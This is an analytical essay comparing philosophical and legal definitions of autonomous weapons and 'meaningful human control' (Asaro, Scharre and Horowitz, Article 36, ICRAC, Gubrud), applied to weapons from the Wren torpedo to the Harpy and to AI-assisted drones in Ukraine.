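Much ordinary fighting would fail Asaro's conditions if they were taken literally. An infantryman under fire from a window must decide in a second or two, with little information and under extreme stress. Asaro can excuse him, because he distinguishes the allowances people make for soldiers under duress from the standard for a good decision. The distinction is reasonable, but it means his conditions work better as design requirements for a targeting system than as a test of whether a particular shot was legitimate. They also don't specify how much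 time or information is enough, a question that later definitions of human control were meant to settle.

In the 2012 article, Asaro wrote that a human must be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force. By the Geneva meeting of March 2014, he had adopted Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" and defined autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and direct force against them without it. By that definition, no weapon can be both autonomous and under meaningful human control. Speaking for ICRAC in 2019, Asaro concluded that states that genuinely wanted such control would not use autonomous weapons. Someone who thinks an operator can keep a Harpy under meaningful human control by confining it to a small area is therefore using the phrase in a different sense.

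### Weapons that already kill people nobody considered

An artillery battery that shells a wood at night kills whoever is there, and no one has considered those lives individually. If Asaro requires a decision about each person, he rules out much of modern warfare. If a decision about the attack as a whole is enough, the officer who launches a Harpy seems to have made that decision too.

At the 2014 meeting, Asaro accepted that artillery gunners do not consciously target particular people, but said that a human still makes the targeting decision, with an understanding of the weapon and its likely impact. This reply has some force, because a battery commander knows where and when the shells will land, while a Harpy's operator may not know where or when it will strike. But the difference lies in how much the person knows when she launches the attack, which is a matter of degree. An officer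 who sends a Harpy for ten minutes over a valley she has just surveyed may know more about what it will hit than a gunner firing on a two-day-old report. Asaro's reply therefore counts against weapons that search a wide area for a long time, but a ban on the whole class would need further argument.

Mines are a worse precedent for defenders of autonomous weapons. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks these mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who lives and who dies. Yet anti-tank mines and sea mines remain lawful, even though they also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

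Sparrow later moved towards an argument about respect for the enemy in *Robots and Respect* (2016). A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the supposed moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". It is hard to see how killing the soldier in the wood with a shell shows more respect than killing the same soldier with a loitering munition.

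### Due process on a battlefield

IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants because they are combatants, without a hearing on what each one has done. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the right to life still applies in war, but that the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary. If so, a machine that follows those laws when it kills an enemy soldier does not kill arbitrarily, and human rights add nothing to the IHL argument. The U.S. Delegation (2015) to the Geneva talks linked human rights law to policing, border control and crowd control, where governments use force on their own populations.

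Asaro concedes much of this. He said in 2014 that killing without meaningful human control might be lawful under existing IHL, but that it would be arbitrary and might be deeply immoral. His argument is then a case for changing the law. He sees a basis for that change in the Martens clause, which appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent. According to a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, the clause dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, and versions of it appear in the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols. Asaro reads it as a source of new law as well as a stopgap, and later wrote a chapter on it, *Jus Nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause* (2016).

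He also points out that permission to kill is not a reason to kill. For example, a patrol capturing a bridge may lawfully shoot the two guards asleep there, but if it can tie them up at no risk, it should. A weapon instructed to "attack enemy soldiers" would shoot them. Engineers could program some restraint, but they would have to anticipate when it would be needed.

Surrender is perhaps the nearest thing to due process in battle. A soldier who raises his hands is claiming that the rule permitting his death no longer applies in his case, and someone has to be there to recognise that claim. Sparrow's column of prisoners shows how this can go wrong. But the crew of a high-altitude bomber or a distant gun may be no better able to accept a surrender, so this doesn't set autonomous weapons apart either. Asaro's due process argument is much stronger for the depot sentry or an armed police robot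 than for a battle between armies.

### Dignity

At the 2014 meeting Asaro argued that it matters how and why people die, even in war. The law reflects this by using the attacker's intentions to distinguish a tragic accident from a war crime. He compared killing by machine to slavery and torture, which are wrong both because they cause suffering and because they lower the value of human life generally. Heyns extended the claim to enemy combatants whom an army may otherwise lawfully kill.

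The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted in 2016 that autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way other weapons do not. People under bombardment suffer the same terror and wounds whether a pilot, a remote operator or a computer releases the bombs. In a 2019 article, Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, found that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. A soldier who burns to death after a careful, well-informed officer orders the use of a flamethrower has had the human decision that Asaro asks for, but it is hard to call his death more dignified than a quick one from a machine.

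Asaro can answer that his concern is what such killing does to everyone, not only what the victim experiences. That addresses Birnbacher's point about suffering, but it commits Asaro to a claim about society that he supports with analogies but no evidence. He allows that the objection may begin as a feeling of disgust. He says it is an empirical question whether most people share the feeling, and if they do, the Martens clause gives it legal weight.

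By May 2025, Asaro was defending a narrower position. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations*, delivered at the UN for ICRAC, he followed the ICRC in accepting regulated autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, but not on people (Asaro, 2025). He argued that attacking a tank destroys a threat, though the tank's crew may die, whereas the goal of attacking a person is to kill. Designing a machine to target people also means authorising their deaths in advance.

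This statement is easier to defend than Asaro's 2012 position, since it would permit the Harpy. It also gives up a good deal, because in 2012 he wanted a considered human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, and here the men in the tank die without anyone having considered that particular tank. He was speaking for an organisation, so the statement may be a compromise, but it replaces a rule about how people decide with one that depends partly on what the weapon attacks.

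### From duty to treaty

The treaty that Asaro proposed in 2012 would prohibit a way of deciding to use force, regardless of the weapon used. Most earlier arms treaties ban particular weapons, such as poison gas or blinding lasers, because of their effects. Under Asaro's, the same missile would be lawful if a person chose the target and unlawful if a computer did. The rule would not go out of date as hardware changed, but it would be hard to police. An inspector can find a banned gas in a tank, but may learn little by examining a weapon such as the Mini Harpy if only a software setting determines whether the operator must confirm an attack or can merely stop it. Asaro says only that the ban should be about as difficult to implement as other arms treaties.

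Anderson and Waxman thought any such treaty unworkable because autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive in small steps. They imagine peacekeepers in a city who use small armed robots to look for snipers. At first the robot alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. Later it fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Then the army worries that an enemy will jam or hack the radio link, so it cuts the link and lets the robot run on its own programming. Each change solves a practical problem. They argued that states would never agree on the point at which the robot becomes a prohibited weapon. They added that American allies who worried about China would want the latest technology, that some parties to a treaty would cheat, and that a ban might block weapons that could spare civilians.

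Asaro replied that inventing a technology is different from adopting it, and that all technologies develop in small steps. In his view, Anderson and Waxman had inverted the slippery slope argument by treating the ease of each step as a reason to accept the final outcome. He would draw the line where a person is no longer meaningfully involved in each decision to use force. In the peacekeepers' case, that line falls fairly clearly at the point where the soldier stops approving attacks and can only veto them. But Asaro makes the line less clear by suggesting that a treaty might exempt supervisory systems. He argued in 2014 that supporters must show that sparing civilians is a likely outcome, not merely a possible one. Only a handful of countries formally review their new weapons, so he saw no reason to assume that the careful designs would be the ones to spread.

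Both sides wrote as though autonomous weapons lay mostly in the future. Asaro said in 2012 that they did not exist, and Anderson (2017) still called them "thus far merely hypothetical". Yet Israel had been selling the Harpy, which fits Asaro's definition, since the 1990s. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman had already counted Phalanx and the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences as existing examples.

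The weapons armies have deployed since then support Anderson and Waxman's account of how the technology would develop. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 munitions programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though the investigators did not establish that one had selected and killed a person by itself. In Ukraine, manufacturers have responded to jamming by fitting small drones with software that keeps them on a target after the link fails. The pilot usually still picks the target, so these drones are only partway along the path that Anderson and Waxman described.

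None of this shows that the remaining steps are inevitable. In 2012 Asaro compared autonomous weapons to electric cars, which had existed for a century though no one was sure they would take over. Subsidies and emissions rules have since done a great deal to help electric cars pass a fifth of new car sales worldwide, which fits his claim that adoption depends on what societies choose. Anderson and Waxman also weakened their own case in 2013 by predicting that genuine autonomy in weapons would probably remain rare. If armies need it only in special circumstances, they would lose less from a ban with exemptions for missile defence than Anderson and Waxman suggest.

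Earlier weapons bans support Asaro's argument less than they once did. He cited the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which had not ended the use of either weapon but had made both harder to sell at a profit or use without repercussions. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

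## Scharre's spectrums of autonomy and where actual weapons fall

Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They argue that a weapon can become more autonomous in three independent ways, and reject the single scale from human control to machine control that Anderson, Waxman and Asaro all used.

### Three dimensions

One dimension is the command relationship between person and machine, described by the labels *in*, *on* and *out of the loop*. Another is the machine's complexity. People often call a device *automatic* if it responds mechanically to its surroundings, like a toaster or a tripwire, and *automated* if it follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some reserve *autonomous* for machines that learn, or whose behaviour nobody could predict directly from their code. The third is the function the machine performs.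 A self-driving car, for example, steers and brakes by itself, but its passenger chooses the destination.

A landmine and a toaster are close together on two of these dimensions. Both work by a simple switch, and Scharre and Horowitz class both as having the human out of the loop once activated. The toaster is a slightly awkward example because a person can stop it early. The mine is far more dangerous because of its function.

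A Nest thermostat, which learns a household's habits, is more complex than a mechanical one, but both regulate an empty house without supervision. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre describes returning from a summer holiday to a house at 84 degrees Fahrenheit (29°C), though he had set his Nest to 70 (21°C) the night before. He had forgotten a feature that changed the setting when a sensor detected no movement in the hallway. The Nest had no more control over the house than a mechanical thermostat would have had, but Scharre found its behavior harder to predict.

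A complex machine can also be under tighter control than a simple one. The Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, is far more sophisticated than a Second World War torpedo, and its operators can give it a new target in flight by satellite link. A submarine crew had no control over a torpedo once they had fired it.

Before Scharre and Horowitz argued that autonomy is not a single scale, the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) to abandon "levels of autonomy", schemes that rate a whole vehicle on one scale. The board pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because a computer may handle some functions while others need a person, and that this division can change during a mission. It also thought the schemes made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. The board was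 not trying to restrain autonomous weapons, and it complained that the armed forces used autonomy too little.

The board's argument also raises some problems for giving each weapon a single label. Scharre and Horowitz avoid most of them by labeling a weapon only by how it selects and engages specific targets. Even then, the right label for a drone can change in mid-flight if its radio link fails.

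### From the Wren to the Harpy

The Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. According to *Army of None*, two German submarines sank when their own homing torpedoes circled back on them, and crews learned to dive and go silent after firing. Scharre and Horowitz still class the Wren as having a human in the loop. A crew had found a particular ship and fired at it, and the microphones only corrected the aim.

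A fighter pilot who attacks from beyond visual range never sees the target, even as a picture. A computer identifies possible targets, usually from radar data. The pilot decides whether to fire based on this information, each aircraft's height and speed, and any reply from its identification transponder. Some missiles lock on to the target before launch. Others fly to a point in the sky, switch on their own radar and attack whatever matches their parameters. American pilots call this second method going "maddog" because the missile will go after the first target it detects. The pilot must time and aim the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the missile's field of view when its radar comes on. These tactics keep the human in the loop, because the same missile fired carelessly into a busy sky could hit an aircraft nobody had chosen.

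Aegis, which has defended American warships since 1983, has a human on the loop. People set rules in advance about which threats it should attack, which can depend on a threat's speed and direction. In automatic mode the system fires at anything that meets the rules, while operators watch and can stop it. As with Phalanx, there may be no time for people to approve each shot. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 states that had or were developing supervised defences like this, including systems that protect bases and vehicles. They accept that an operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but she can prevent further ones. She is also on the same ship or base as the system, so she can physically disable it if its software fails.

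Scharre and Horowitz found only two weapons in service with the human fully out of the loop: the Harpy and the PMK-2, a sea mine used by Russia and China that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. An ordinary sea mine explodes where it lies, but the PMK-2's retired American counterpart had a range of 8,000 yards (about seven kilometres), according to *Army of None*.

### Two tests applied to the same weapons

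Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon system by what it is intended to do. Such a weapon "is intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to engage. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has chosen. They use "decision" only for what the human does, to avoid arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

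The Pentagon's definition is slightly different. It covers any weapon that *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, regardless of how its makers or users intend it to work. The Pentagon updated the policy containing this definition in 2023, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* that the policy does not require a human in the loop.

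Asaro asks whether a weapon automates the target or engage step. He named few weapons in 2012, so most entries in his column of the table apply his definition to weapons he did not discuss.

| Weapon | Asaro | Scharre and Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Wren torpedo | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Air-to-air missile that locks on after launch | Probably not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Unclear | Semi-autonomous |
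| Aegis in automatic mode | Autonomous, but a treaty might exempt it | Autonomous, with human supervision |
| Anti-tank mine | Autonomous, or at least a precursor | Outside the discussion |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The pilot who fires the air-to-air missile makes a deliberate decision about a particular aircraft, as Asaro's definition requires. But Asaro also wants the person to be well informed, and this pilot depends on a computer's identification. Asaro counts "certain guided missiles" among the precursors of autonomous weapons but doesn't specify which. Scharre and Horowitz's classification doesn't depend on how much the pilot knows, so a human has still chosen the target even if the computer has mistaken an airliner for a bomber.

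The Sensor Fuzed Weapon raises the question of what counts as a "specific group". An aircraft drops a canister over a column of tanks, and the canister releases ten smaller munitions. Each munition throws out four discs with laser and infrared sensors, and a disc that detects a vehicle below fires a metal slug into its roof. The pilot chose the column, but nobody chose which tank each of the forty discs would hit. Scharre and Horowitz consider the choice of column enough. Asaro accepts artillery fire, so he could accept this too, but he also demands a decision about the lives at stake, and choosing a column may not meet that demand.

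The phrase "specific group" can be read even more broadly. Suppose a satellite photographs three radars in a valley at noon, and an hour later an officer sends three Harpies to destroy those radars. By the wording of the definition, she seems to be using a semi-autonomous weapon. But if a fourth radar has arrived in the meantime, a Harpy may hit that one instead. Scharre and Horowitz would presumably reply that IAI designed the Harpy to search for targets nobody has identified. But then the definition depends on the designer's intention, whereas for the air-to-air missile it depended on the pilot's tactics.

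Both tests count Aegis as autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz object to definitions that cover weapons in wide use, but their own covers defences in about 30 states. They call these an exception because the systems protect places with people in them, attack objects rather than people, and operate under supervision. Those are good reasons to treat Aegis leniently, but only supervision appears in their definitions. Asaro's suggested exemptions lead to much the same result, and also include reactive armour (plates on a tank that explode outwards when hit).

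The clearest disagreement concerns mines. Nobody decides which vehicle an anti-tank mine will destroy, so Asaro's definition covers it, although he describes mines as precursors. Scharre and Horowitz's definition, taken literally, also seems to cover it, but they set mines aside because such simple devices are predictable and somebody usually knows where they are. The first reason relies on the mines' simplicity, even though they had just separated complexity from the command relationship.

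### Freedom to search

Scharre later gave a better reason. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016) emphasised the weapon's freedom to select its own targets over a wide area. *Army of None* makes this the central idea: "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." A mine cannot search for targets. Each disc of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon has a few seconds to find a tank beneath it, while a Harpy has two and a half hours to find a radar.

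This explains the classifications better than the 2015 definition did, but it makes autonomy a matter of degree, and Scharre gives no figure for how much searching is too much. Mines also remain a difficulty because they have almost no freedom in space but, as he concedes, nearly unlimited freedom in time, which is why landmines go on killing civilians long after a war has ended.

A wide search is also risky for the military. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could fly beyond the horizon and hunt for Soviet ships by itself. Suppose such a missile takes half an hour to arrive and its target can sail at 30 knots, about 55 kilometres an hour. The ship could then be anywhere within 28 kilometres of its last known position, an area of some 2,400 square kilometres. If the flight takes an hour, the area is four times as large. The missile could not reliably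 tell a warship from a merchant ship, so a larger search area increased the chance of hitting the wrong one.

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the missile, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also didn't want to waste an expensive missile on an empty stretch of sea, and the feature he most wanted in a future weapon was a data link. Scharre concluded that armed forces might use autonomous hunting more once they had drones that could return with their weapons unused.

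### Where a ban could draw its line

Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), identified two sensible places to draw the line. The lower one is the point where a machine selects specific targets, however simple the machine. That line is fairly clear and would cover the Harpy, but it would also cover Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and the systems that shoot down rockets fired at tanks. States that depend on these defences would be unlikely to sign such a ban without exemptions. An even lower line, covering every weapon that guides itself to a moving target, would also include ordinary homing missiles.

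The other line is high, and applies only to machines capable of some advanced form of reasoning. People commonly worry more about a weapon that thinks than about one with a clever fuse, and Scharre agrees that complexity matters because it makes failures harder to foresee. A ban drawn at this line might never apply to any weapon, because none in use in 2014 came close to it and Scharre expected the line to keep moving. When computers mastered chess, for example, people decided that chess had not required intelligence.

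Advances in AI have weakened that last objection, since a language model can now reason about an ambiguous target, but complexity is still a poor test. A drone that recognises trucks with a neural network is hard to predict from its code, even if a pilot chooses every truck it hits. The Harpy only has to match a radar signal, yet it attacks targets no person has chosen. A ban based on complexity could therefore prohibit the drone and permit the Harpy.

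A treaty could instead start from the low line and distinguish between weapons by features outside the three dimensions. Scharre and Horowitz list several that affect how dangerous a weapon is, including whether it moves, how large an area it covers, how many civilians are likely to be there, whether it attacks people or objects, and how much it can destroy. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a patrolling robot that shoots intruders may have the same command relationship, but few people would want the same rule for both. The Geneva negotiators later included limits of this kind in their draft.

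### Gubrud's reply and the moral threshold

Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons would not hold. His main example was the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet and identify the ship it will attack, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud objected that if a weapon counts as semi-autonomous because a human named the target beforehand, even the Terminator might qualify, provided a person had sent it.

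He also rejected the idea that only the human decides. As the missile approaches an unknown ship, its computer compares radar and infrared signals with a database and produces a score. If the score is above a threshold, the missile attacks. The threshold cannot be complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything. So an officer may have chosen a particular cruiser, but the missile attacks whatever scores high enough, and in bad weather that might be another ship.

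Gubrud would call any system autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, even when it does exactly what its user wanted, so the Wren qualifies. Scharre and Horowitz had objected that such a definition would make autonomous weapons over seventy years old and the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the debate is about the future. His treaty would use the broad definition and then list what remained lawful. It would allow defences against incoming munitions, subject to supervision, limits on range and a ban on automatically firing back at the attacker. It would ban weapons that hunt for targets, such as the anti-ship missile.

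Gubrud's definition is easier to apply, because an engineer can establish whether a weapon needs another signal from a person to complete its attack. But states would still face hard choices in negotiating every exemption. The definition also puts a missile fired at one visible aircraft in the same class as a Harpy, which obscures a difference that matters when judging what the attacker knew. Scharre's later emphasis on freedom partly answers the point about the anti-ship missile. A weapon that must find a chosen ship again among many others has more freedom than one already locked on to it, and deserves more scrutiny even if both have the same label.

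Critics also charge that talk of spectrums hides a moral threshold. If each new weapon is only slightly more autonomous than the last, no government has to admit that it has handed over the decision to kill. Asaro acknowledged that shared and supervisory control can blur the boundary he drew, but thought engineers could also design systems to make it clearer.

Autonomy can vary along a spectrum and still have a threshold, just as the law sets a limit on blood alcohol for drivers even though it varies continuously. Scharre and Horowitz put the threshold at the choice of specific targets, and they differ from Asaro mainly over what crossing it means. He thinks it makes the killing illegitimate, whereas they think it raises serious questions that need study before anyone proposes a ban. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from March 2026, Horowitz said that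 the law requires human responsibility for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous weapon. On his view, a commander who uses a Harpy is still responsible, though she exercises that responsibility differently.

The critics are right that the vocabulary can be abused. A government could truthfully describe a weapon as merely "automated", meaning that its software is simple, even when no human chooses its targets. The remedy, which Scharre and Horowitz themselves recommend, is to specify the function each time.

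### Drones that finish the attack alone

In 2014 Scharre thought that armed forces would generally prefer weapons with a link to a human, but he expected jamming to force a difficult choice about what a drone may do when it loses that link. A drone that may then attack only targets a person has already selected is semi-autonomous, while one that may attack whatever it finds is autonomous. Jamming is now routine in Ukraine, and both sides there use drones with AI (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, NPR).

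In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), in a Norwegian engineering magazine, reported that pilots still flew the drones to the target by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. In August, an analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment told the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал about drones that can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut the operator's link (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). Ukraine was using such drones more and more. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discussed whether jamming would lose its effect and whether dummy targets could fool the guidance software. The Allies had used a similar trick against the Wren, towing noisemakers behind their ships.

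These reports are consistent with three ways of attacking. In the simplest, a pilot sees a truck on his screen and marks it, the link fails, and the drone flies on into the truck. By Scharre's test, this is semi-autonomous, much like a missile that locks on before launch. The attack also passes Asaro's test if the pilot had a clear view and enough time. By Gubrud's definition, the drone is autonomous once it needs nothing more from the pilot. If an ambulance pulls up beside the truck in the last few seconds, the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

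Sometimes the software finds the target before the operator does. A speaker in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, says that the operator may not see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. If the operator then approves the attack, the drone is still semi-autonomous by Scharre's test, and the operator is in much the same position as a fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range. Whether the operator has made the informed decision that Asaro requires depends on whether he can see what is in the square before he approves the attack.

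In the last case, the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, and the drone attacks the first vehicle it recognises. Under both Asaro's test and the 2015 definition, that drone is an autonomous weapon, although one that searches a single field for a minute has far less freedom than a Harpy. The title of Martyshchenko's report, which means "Found it, struck it. Already without an operator", suggests that some drones work this way, but it does not establish whether a person had already chosen the target or how widely the drone could search. Valle's article describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. There is therefore good evidence that drones in Ukraine finish attacks on targets people have chosen, but weaker evidence that they routinely choose targets themselves.

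Of Scharre's three dimensions, the function being automated has clearly changed. Software now does the final steering that a pilot used to do by hand, and in some drones it also spots the target. The machines have also become more complex, since recognising a truck in a video takes far more computation than following a propeller's noise. The command relationship has changed for the last stretch of the flight, when the pilot may be unable to intervene, but much less for the choice of target.

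Cheaper weapons may change that. McGrath did not want to waste an expensive missile on a search that might find nothing, but a small attack drone costs a tiny fraction as much, so a commander loses little by sending one to look. Hunting can become worthwhile even if drones are not reusable, as Scharre expected them to be. According to Kakissis, President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

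## What would make human control meaningful: the competing definitions

A drone pilot who loses his radio link loses control of the last seconds of an attack. But a person can also be present for the whole attack and still lack control. Suppose a soldier in a closed room is ordered to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the soldier doesn't know where the weapon is, what it hits or why the bulb came on. There is a human in the loop for every shot, yet hardly anyone would say he controls the weapon.

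Writers who agree on little else use this case. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, cites it as evidence that putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre used it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) to work out what the word "meaningful" excludes. Their example of the opposite extreme is a person who kills an enemy with a sword or bare hands.

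Most modern weapons fall somewhere in between. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range also presses a button because of what a machine displays, and she may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre consider her in control because she combines the display with what she knows about the missile, the likely targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Since the pilot and the soldier both press a button in response to a machine, a definition has to distinguish them by what each knows and how each uses that knowledge.

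### Article 36: information, action and accountability

British ministers were already promising human control when Article 36 coined its phrase. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as "entirely legal" if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. It listed three requirements, and allowed that there might be others:

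- **Information.** The operator and the others who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- **Action.** A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

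The soldier with the light bulb satisfies the action clause, which rules out weapons that attack unless somebody objects, but he fails the information clause. The accountability clause would be easy to abuse by itself, since an army could name the soldier as the responsible person. It is fair only if the person held responsible for the attack also had the information.

These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects.

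Article 36 (2016) gave a fuller reason for this. The law of war applies its tests to each attack, but armies have some freedom to decide what counts as one. Suppose a commander treats the destruction of every air-defence radar in a province as a single attack and launches forty loitering munitions over a week. She might reasonably judge the total harm acceptable, even though several of the strikes would be unlawful if assessed separately. Weapons that search for longer and over wider areas make it tempting to stretch the word "attack", which weakens the human judgement the law relies on without any change to the rules. Article 36 concluded that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement, and must not set its own military objective.

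The 2016 version also revised the list. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent to its users, who need accurate information about it, the context and the outcome they want. Accountability extends beyond the commander to the people who produce the weapon and supply the information. The main addition is that a weapon that operates for longer may need some means for a person to stop it, because knowledge of an area goes out of date. Article 36 argued that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, though a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. It did not specify how much control is enough.

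### ICRAC's conditions and the catapult

ICRAC (2014) proposed a stricter standard at the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons. Under its "minimum necessary conditions", the commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to notice and respond to any changes since the attack was planned. She must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental and possible accidental effects. Finally, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

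The awareness condition covers the case of a mobile radar that drives into a town after the weapon is launched. The deliberation condition excludes the soldier with the light bulb, but it also excludes a well-informed person who is rushed, who would satisfy Article 36's 2013 list. The abort condition makes it possible to carry out the duty in Additional Protocol I to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

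Horowitz and Scharre objected that this definition would prohibit even the catapult. Since at least the catapult's invention, people have attacked without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area, and for most of history they could not call back a projectile. Horowitz and Scharre argued that if a definition implies that human control has hardly ever existed in war, it cannot show what is new about autonomy.

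The objection succeeds against ICRAC's wording, because the three conditions aren't limited to autonomous weapons and no commander has "full" awareness. Article 36's term "adequate" is easier to defend, and Horowitz and Scharre preferred it.

The best reply is that a catapult's crew chooses the target before firing, and the stone either hits that stretch of wall or misses. A stone thrown 250 metres at an angle of 45 degrees is in the air for about seven seconds, so very little can change on the way and a means of aborting would hardly ever be useful. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), control over a projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its effects and on the uncertainties that could alter the outcome in the meantime. With a Harpy, the delay can be hours, and one of the uncertainties is which radar it will attack. Awareness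 and a means of aborting compensate for the fact that nobody has chosen the specific radar at launch. Horowitz and Scharre can hardly dismiss this difference, because they rely on it to distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons.

The reply preserves ICRAC's purpose, but ICRAC would have to rewrite its conditions to cover only weapons that select their own targets. Some of those weapons are also in uncontroversial use. The SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, searches a small area for anything that matches a profile, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and strikes the first match. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander has at least chosen the area shortly before firing, and the search is brief. Even the narrower conditions would prohibit the shell because nobody can abort its attack, so ICRAC would also have to relax them.

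### Horowitz and Scharre: what armies already do

Horowitz and Scharre worked in the other direction. They looked at how people control weapons in accepted use, from a squad storming a building to a ship firing missiles over the horizon, and asked what the cases had in common. They arrived at three components:

- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
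- Design and testing of the weapon, and proper training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

The soldier with the light bulb fails the requirement of an informed decision. For the requirement of sufficient information, the law determines how much is enough, and people can share the work of meeting this requirement. A bomber crew may rely on the lawyers and staff who approved a building as a target, as long as each person is responsible for their own part. Design, testing and training allow a missile that nobody can recall to count as controlled, because a trained operator understands how it will behave and where not to use it.

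This definition is more permissive than it first appears, because it requires a conscious decision about the use of weapons but not necessarily about a particular target. An officer who launches a Harpy after studying the area for a week has made such a decision. A weapon can therefore be autonomous by Scharre and Horowitz's own definition and still be under meaningful human control, though the definition Asaro had adopted by 2014 rules this out.

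The information component also depends on the disputed question of what the law requires. If IHL requires a human judgement about each target, the officer with the Harpy does not have enough information, because she doesn't know which radar it will find. If IHL requires only that every strike comply with the rules, she may have enough. Horowitz and Scharre also left open the level at which someone must exercise control. When a squad enters a building, the general who wrote the rules of engagement, the local commander who sent the squad and the soldier who fires have all made decisions that matter. In *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, a short version of their paper published by Just Security, they called their criteria "merely a starting point".

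### Help in obeying the law, or a further rule

Suppose a munition searches for targets without anyone's approval and, over years of war, never makes an unlawful attack. Whether its use is acceptable depends on the purpose of requiring meaningful human control, and Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two interpretations of that purpose.

On the modest reading, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. The same law applies whether a soldier kills directly, fires from a remotely operated vehicle or sends a machine that selects the target. The standard is met if the munition complies with the law and its users can rely on it to keep complying.

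On the other reading, which they call maximalist, meaningful human control is a separate principle alongside distinction and proportionality. Complying with the existing rules is therefore necessary but not enough, and using the munition is illegal despite its record. Some who hold this view think the principle has always been implicit in the law, and that nobody needed to state it while every use of force involved direct human control.

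Horowitz and Scharre cite Asaro as an example of that last position. The description fits his 2012 article reasonably well, but by 2014 he was arguing partly for a rule that states have yet to adopt. The perfect munition would violate the requirement in both versions of his argument. Article 36 also combines both views, since it reads IHL as already requiring human judgement over each attack and wants an explicit rule partly to stop that requirement from eroding.

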